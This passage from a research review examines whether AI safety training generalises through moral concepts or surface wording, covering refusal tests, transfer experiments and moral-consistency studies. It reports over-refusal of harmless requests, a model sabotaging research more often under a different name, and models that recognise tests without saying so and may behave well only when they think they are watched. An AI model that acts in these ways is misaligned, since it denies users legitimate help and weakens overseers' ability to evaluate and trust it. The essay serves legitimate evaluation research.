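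Jagadeesh and colleagues then reused the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, so the model had to be rewarded for the beneficial behaviour, not just exposed to difficult situations. The reward for that behaviour contained no argument for why caution or honesty matters, so broad transfer does not require explanations. However, some criteria rewarded the model for stating risks or uncertainty, so training may still have encouraged it to write out part of its reasoning.

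Part of the improvement could come from the new model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13% to 24% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But in cases where neither model refused, the new model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals explain only some of the gain.

Kutasov and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind when they made safety training more varied. They added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools, which the model never needed, to ordinary harmful chat requests. The model then improved faster in the dilemmas where it acted with tools. A model that seems to lack a concept may therefore mainly need training in a wider range of situations.

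In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one kind of harm also makes a model safer on others. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained copies of it on 500 ordinary tasks and 500 harmful requests of one kind, either harassment or illegal acts. A larger model had revised each response to fit one of four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to humans. On a broad set of harmful requests, even the least successful copy gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original. The copies also improved on kinds of harm that the researchers had removed from their training data.

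The test set contained only harmful requests, so a broader habit of refusing would have produced the same result. The 500 ordinary tasks might not have stopped the copies from also refusing harmless requests that used alarming language.

The results of Del Pinal and colleagues' second test are harder to explain by refusals. They asked the models whether they would say, for example, that people should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. Models trained with the constitution about consequences agreed more with consequentialist statements and less with statements about duty, while models trained with the constitution about duties did the opposite. This happened even when all the harmful requests in training concerned harassment or illegal acts. The results were less clear for obedience, and the original model already agreed with most statements about virtue.

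Del Pinal and colleagues argue that the training did not just bring out a generic "good assistant", because then every copy would have had the same moral views. That seems right, but the views may still have been shallow. Responses revised to fit a theory probably contain some of its vocabulary, and a model that had learned to write about outcomes could agree with statements about them without considering outcomes when making a decision. Dilemmas in which the theories recommend different actions would be a better test.

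### How far one value spreads

If training connects behaviour to concepts that the model already has, those concepts should help predict which other behaviours will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using either SFT or preference optimisation, and measured how each model's adherence to the other values changed in scenarios where two values conflict.

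Suppose a model acts in line with value $v_2$ at a rate of $a$ before training on value $v_1$ and $a'$ afterwards. Their measure of transfer is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

If training on honesty raises adherence to fairness from 60% to 70%, it closes a quarter of the gap to 100%, so $G$ is 0.25. If it instead halves adherence from 60% to 30%, $G$ is −0.5.

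The researchers then tried to predict transfer before any of this training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The researchers also computed a direction for each value from the base model's activations on responses that supported or opposed it. The best methods based on a model's internals reached a correlation of 0.45. Because transfer from one value to another can differ from transfer in reverse, no measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89.

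The responses used to find the directions may share a tone as well as a value, so a warm style could link kindness to patience. To check whether the text alone was enough to predict transfer, Liu and colleagues used a standard text-similarity model to compare the same responses. Its predictions were better than those from the descriptions but worse than those from the activations, so the activations held useful information that the similarity model did not pick up from the wording.

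The result favours the concept-first account, since training on one value tended to spread along relationships already present in the model. These relationships were similar across models from different developers, with an average correlation of 0.84, possibly because the models learned from similar text. However, a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation in transfer unexplained. The method also relies on similarity between directions, and a direction that tracks a value in ordinary responses could still include cues other than the value itself.

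In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. Models trained on sets whose directions were more alike kept to their values more reliably after a contrary response was inserted into the conversation (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no clear relationship with this robustness.

### A concept or a character?

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects a character, which would explain why training on health advice reduces cheating in code. In human writing, people who are careful and honest about medicine tend to be honest elsewhere, so making the assistant more like such a person should change its conduct in both areas without the model needing to learn anything new about honesty.

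Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test part of this idea most directly in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They propose that a model has a default character, the one it adopts without special instructions, and that this character also influences its behaviour under other instructions. Training that changes the default character should therefore affect behaviour widely, while training under an instruction to play a very different character should affect only that character.

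They trained 120 models on four behaviours under 15 system prompts. One behaviour was mentioning goblins in response to ordinary questions. For each model, they compared how often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt and under other prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved them, the more the behaviour was confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also did so widely under other prompts.

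Zhao and colleagues found that bringing a prompted character closer to the model's default changed how far behaviour learned under that prompt spread to other prompts. They first used unrelated web text to train Qwen3-4B to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, and then taught it to cheat on programming tests under the same prompt. Without the first stage, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others, and adding that stage eliminated the difference. For goblins, the difference fell only from 62 to 51 points, so distance from the default character is not the only factor.

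A verbal habit such as mentioning goblins can spread as widely as cheating. The number of evaluations that improve is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has learned a moral concept. Any kind of behaviour may spread because training changed the character the model adopts when answering most questions.

The kinds of behaviour that spread to new cases are better evidence that a model has learned concepts than how far the behaviour spreads. In the cheese experiment, models trained on the same examples developed different preferences in new areas, depending on the reasons given in their documents. Del Pinal and colleagues' models differed according to the moral theory behind their training responses, and Liu and colleagues could partly predict which values would change together. It would be hard to explain all three results as a habit of wording. The models seem to have used concepts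 such as affordability or duty to extend the training to new cases.

None of these experiments shows that post-training created those concepts. Base models are trained on a great deal of text about cheap goods, moral duties and honest doctors, so post-training could have produced all of these results by attaching existing concepts to the assistant. The concept and character explanations are compatible on this account, because a character with stable values organises concepts, and selecting that character can connect many of them to behaviour at once. This explains broad transfer from small datasets more simply than the learning of a new concept does, and current evidence favours it.

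It also suggests how the transfer could fail. If good behaviour belongs to a character, it may weaken when the prompt brings out a different one. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instructed models to act as a harmful medical adviser, their new model's average health score fell from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's fell from 0.40 to 0.14. The training had made the good character harder to displace, but the instructions still weakened it.

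## Evaluations that can tell form from concept

A high score on a refusal or ethics test usually fits both the form-first and the concept-first account, because the cue and the concept appear together in the questions. Kim and Kim's two models, for example, did equally well on AdvBench despite differing greatly in over-refusal. Ethics questions can often be answered from their wording too. If a question asks whether someone was wrong to betray a friend, a model can answer from the word "betray" alone. To separate the accounts, a test needs cases where the cue and the concept lead to different responses.

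### A crossed test

One way to build such cases is to include every combination of harm and wording. The table gives an example of each combination, with invented refusal rates for two models.

| Request | Example | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | How do I poison my neighbour's dog? | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, neutral wording | What could I leave by the fence so next door's dog never barks again? | 85% | 15% |
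| Harmless, alarming wording | How do I kill the fleas on my dog? | 15% | 85% |
| Harmless, neutral wording | How do I stop my dog digging up the lawn? | 5% | 5% |

An evaluation that used only the first and last rows would give both models the same score, 95%, because each refuses 95% of the harmful requests and answers 95% of the harmless ones.

Let $r$ be a refusal rate, with a first subscript for harmful ($H$) or safe ($S$) requests and a second for alarming ($A$) or neutral ($N$) wording. The effect of harm is the average difference it makes with the wording held fixed, and the effect of wording is the average difference it makes with harm held fixed:

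$$E_{\text{harm}}=\frac{(r_{HA}-r_{SA})+(r_{HN}-r_{SN})}{2},\qquad E_{\text{wording}}=\frac{(r_{HA}-r_{HN})+(r_{SA}-r_{SN})}{2}$$

For Model A, the effect of harm is $(80+80)/2 = 80$ percentage points and the effect of wording is $(10+10)/2 = 10$ points. For Model B, the two figures are swapped. With 100 requests in each group, sampling error would shift each estimate by up to about 6 points, so the test could easily distinguish the two models.

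The effects of harm and wording need to be reported separately even when the test includes all four groups. If the groups are the same size, the share of correct responses is 50% plus half the effect of harm, whatever the effect of wording. This gives 90% for Model A and 55% for Model B. A third model that refused 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, regardless of wording, would also score 90%.

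Harmful requests in neutral wording are the hardest to write. Removing the alarming words often makes the intention less clear, which may give a model good reason to refuse less often. Human raters should therefore score how harmful each request is, so that researchers can match neutrally worded requests with equally harmful ones in alarming wording. Even with good matching, a large effect of harm shows only that refusals depend on harm or on something that accompanies it in these requests, such as the mention of a neighbour.

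### What over-refusal tests add

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, supplies half of the crossed design. It has 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 harmful ones for contrast. In a recent comparison of training methods by Nguyen and colleagues, refusals of the harmless questions ranged from 1% to 62%.

A low refusal rate on the harmless questions is not enough by itself. After preference optimisation, Yu, Huang and colleagues' Llama model seldom refused these questions, but this was partly because it refused little overall. It also gave harmful responses to about half of the harmful questions.

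XSTest also does not directly test harmful requests in neutral wording. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in alarming wording, 35% of those in neutral wording and 5% of harmless requests in either wording. It would do very well on XSTest, although alarming wording raises its refusal rate by an average of 30 points across harmful and harmless requests. The Gemma model that Nguyen and colleagues trained to reason before answering behaved similarly. It rarely refused the harmless questions but often complied with harmful requests whose intent was disguised.

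*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that refusals in small open models depended mainly on whether a request was harmful. Alarming wording had a smaller effect, mainly causing over-refusal.

XSTest's questions have also been public for three years, so a developer may have trained a model on them or on close imitations. Such a model may have learned that "kill a Python process" is a safe phrase without learning to tell safe requests from harmful ones in general. Newly written questions would be a better test of that general ability.

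### Moral performance and moral competence

Researchers describe a similar problem outside refusals. Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, producing them for morally relevant reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) explains that a test that scores only the answers faces the *facsimile problem*, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it. Asking the model for its reasons does not remove the problem, because it can imitate those too.

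One part of competence is noticing what matters in a situation. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that most test stories already single out what matters. They leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie", so whatever remains is probably important.

In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 stories from earlier research and collected responses to them from six models and members of the public. They then asked 590 people to compare pairs of responses on five aspects of moral reasoning, including whether the responses identified the relevant features. Every model did at least as well as the public on every aspect.

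For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories, removed morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than the public at identifying those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop. According to the fitted statistical model, raters would prefer its response to the human one about 41% of the time, down from 53% in the first experiment. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

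The form-first account would predict this result if the models had relied on loaded words. But the stories also differed in other ways. They were new, whereas the models may have seen the published ones in training, and the added detail would have made the task harder even with the loaded words left in. The researchers also made a demanding comparison by using the best of several human responses to each story. A cleaner experiment would present the same stories with and without loaded words. The models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

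### Choices that change with the wording

Consistency is a second part of competence. If a model bases its decisions on harm, rewording a situation should not change its decision, and raising the stakes should change it in an orderly way or not at all. Libert and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three simulated jobs.

In one job, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, it must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because they couldn't afford it. In the third, a customer of a financial service wants a direct answer about data policy, but the model's instructions favour linking to a web page.

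The researchers wrote each scenario in five paraphrases and at five levels of stakes. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each model 100 times on each of the 25 versions. Either choice was acceptable, and they scored only whether the choices formed a consistent pattern.

For stability under rewording, they compared how often the model acted under each paraphrase. Let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance between the five paraphrases at stakes level $j$, after subtracting the variance expected from chance. The score over the five levels is

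$$S = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{0.3}}$$

where 0.3 is the largest variance that five paraphrases can produce. Suppose that at every level the paraphrases lead a model to act in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of runs. The corrected variance is about 0.048, and $S$ is about 0.6. A model that ignored the paraphrasing would score 1.

Wording strongly affected how often the models acted. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of acting differed by as much as 99 percentage points between two paraphrases at the same level of stakes, and the largest gap exceeded 50 points for eight of the nine models. The response to stakes was much more orderly. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the rate of acting stayed roughly level or moved almost entirely in one direction as the stakes rose. In the terms of the crossed test, these models often show both an effect of the morally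 relevant feature and a large effect of wording.

The 99-point gap is the worst case for one model, and a sharp price threshold could help produce gaps like this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Near the price where its recommendation switches, a slight effect of wording might change the recommendation in almost every run.

Consistency can also come from a simple rule. Several smaller models did well on the chemical leak by siding with the engineer regardless of the stakes. Libert and colleagues partly guarded against this by adding versions in which everyone, including those in authority, favoured the same option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did badly on some of these. It had consistently told the customer about the data policy, and it kept doing so even after the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer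 asked to read the policy online. Success in one job also did not predict success in another. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the data policy.

Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have an underlying policy that surface features disturb, or they may respond to wording with no policy underneath. They suggest that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to current models. That is a strong conclusion from three scenarios, especially when most of the models responded to stakes in an orderly way. Behaviour alone cannot decide between the explanations. For harm, the evidence that a harm direction can control refusals favours the first explanation.

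### Rankings of moral wrongs

A model that weighs moral wrongs against each other should be able to rank them. If it judges cruelty worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should judge cruelty worse than disrespect, a property called *transitivity*. In November 2026, Wasson, Song and colleagues tested models for transitivity in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, using short descriptions of wrongs that violated seven moral principles, including physical care, loyalty and fairness.

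Seven principles give 21 pairs. The researchers presented every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, and asked five models which wrong was worse. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first output token. This produced 60 sets of 21 choices, which they compared with three standards:

| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer for every pair | 36 of 60 |
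| One ranking predicts every answer with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The third standard allows a model to use different rankings on different occasions. If $P_{xy}$ is the probability of judging $x$ worse than $y$, any mixture of rankings must satisfy

$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le 1$$

for every three principles. A model that always judges $x$ worse than $y$ and $y$ worse than $z$, but chooses between $x$ and $z$ at random, has a sum of 1.5 and fails. It still meets the first standard.

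These models met the first standard 60% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a model that picked at random. The 21 choices can be made in about 2.1 million ways, and only 5,040 of those fit a ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the standard in 10 of its 12 sets.

However, some of that order may come from the position of the options rather than from morality. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the two options changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least serious. A preference for one position can even create a ranking. If researchers build the pairs from a fixed list and a model always picks the first option, its choices will rank the principles in the order of the list, and reversing the options will reverse the ranking.

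When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across severity levels and orders, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. They call this an artefact because these rankings matched none of the individual sets. Averaging may instead have cancelled the preference for one position and revealed a weak but real tendency. Even so, the moral principle might not explain that tendency, since people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts at every level. The test also excluded written reasoning, and allowing it might make the choices more consistent.

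### People also fail some of these tests

Wasson and colleagues point out that the order and wording of moral questions affect people's judgements too, and say it remains unsettled whether models are more sensitive to such changes. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public. Inconsistency therefore does not prove that a model has no moral concepts, since many people are also inconsistent.

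The objection is right about that inference. A person may fully understand harm and still give a different answer when someone rephrases a dilemma. Failing these tests is therefore better evidence that something besides the concept also influences a model's choices than that the model lacks the concept.

Models' failures still matter even if people fail some of the same tests. Earlier research found that people's moral choices were transitive when the analysis allowed for variation between occasions, so people do not fail everything that models fail. That comparison is imperfect, because researchers can read a model's probabilities directly but have to estimate a person's from repeated choices, and may have to allow for sampling error. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people and models the same items and judge both by the same standard. For someone deciding whether to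 deploy a model, the human comparison may matter less than the size of the effect, because one model can answer millions of people and a phrase that triggers a mistake can trigger it many times.

### Deployed systems and the recognition of tests

Developers have to judge from tests how a model will behave in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger that its models would act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this danger from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued in part that its alignment assessment would probably have found severe, pervasive misalignment if it existed. The company also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts might be harder to find than it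 expected.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses the company's argument without new tests of the models.

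In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and the model's recognition of tests might have weakened it. The reviewers were more confident in the low risk because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

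A model that behaves well because a scenario looks like a test is relying on a surface cue, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity for blackmail or a company with no history. Rewording the scenario may leave such cues in place, so a model could pass every reworded version and still behave differently in real use.

Models do not always mention that they have recognised a test. To look for unspoken recognition, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one language model to describe an activation in words and another to try to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using this method found cases in which the model represented that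 it was in a test but did not say so, and they supported these findings with other methods.

Such cases show that the model recognised it was being tested, but not that this changed what it did. To test that, researchers could suppress the model's representation of being in a test and see whether it misbehaves more often. Written reasoning may become less useful for this work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

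Lindsey, writing in December 2026 for Anthropic's interpretability team, also says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from people who work on the models, and it carries weight because Anthropic's own experiments have found broad transfer.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are compatible with Lindsey's statement, because public benchmarks already measured all ten problems. Correcting a failure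 that researchers can describe and score is easier than giving a model a character that holds in situations nobody anticipated.

### A sequence of checks

A series of checks can rule out many alternative explanations for a model's behaviour, though no single evaluation can show that the behaviour depends on a concept. The first two checks require only the model's responses, so they are easy to start with. The third requires knowledge of the training data, and the last two usually require access to the model's weights or help from the developer.

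1. Vary the wording. Use the crossed design with several paraphrases of each request, present any options in both orders, and report the widest gap along with the average. The randomness of the model's output deserves the same treatment. In an insider-trading scenario, Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at the least random setting and 53% at a more random one. This check can miss any cue that all the versions share, such as the topic or the chat format.

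2. Change the setting. Put the same requests into another language, the middle of a long conversation or a task with software tools. Llama-3.1-8B, which refused far less often with tools than in conversation, would fail this check even if its refusals in conversation held under rewording. A pass may still depend on telltale words that remain in the request. A failure may mean that the model recognised the harm but did not act on it.

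3. Hold out whole types of situation. If the test concerns blackmail, leave blackmail and close substitutes for it out of the training data, since training close to an evaluation can raise the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Outsiders can seldom verify what a developer left out. A habit can also spread to new situations, as the boxed answers did, so the test should include cases in which the habit gives the wrong response. For refusals, those are harmless requests. Even an unfamiliar situation may be recognisable as a test.

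4. Test again after unrelated fine-tuning. Train a copy of the model on mathematics or chemistry and repeat the earlier checks, because differences between models may appear only at this stage. The result measures durability, which is a separate matter from what the behaviour depends on. A stock apology may survive further training, while a real connection between harm and refusal may not. The pattern of losses is more informative than the total. If the model stops refusing harmful requests in neutral wording but still refuses those in alarming wording, its refusals have come to depend more on the cue.

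5. Compare the behaviour with internal evidence. Test whether a harm probe still works in the settings where the model fails, and whether changing the harm direction changes the decision. A task like reply inversion, where recognising harm calls for "Certainly", helps to separate the decision from the usual words of refusal. If the probe detects harm and the model complies, the concept may be present but disconnected from the behaviour. The probe may also be responding to vocabulary, or to information that the model never uses. If the probe fails too, the model may not represent the harm in that setting, or it may represent it along a direction that the probe does not measure.
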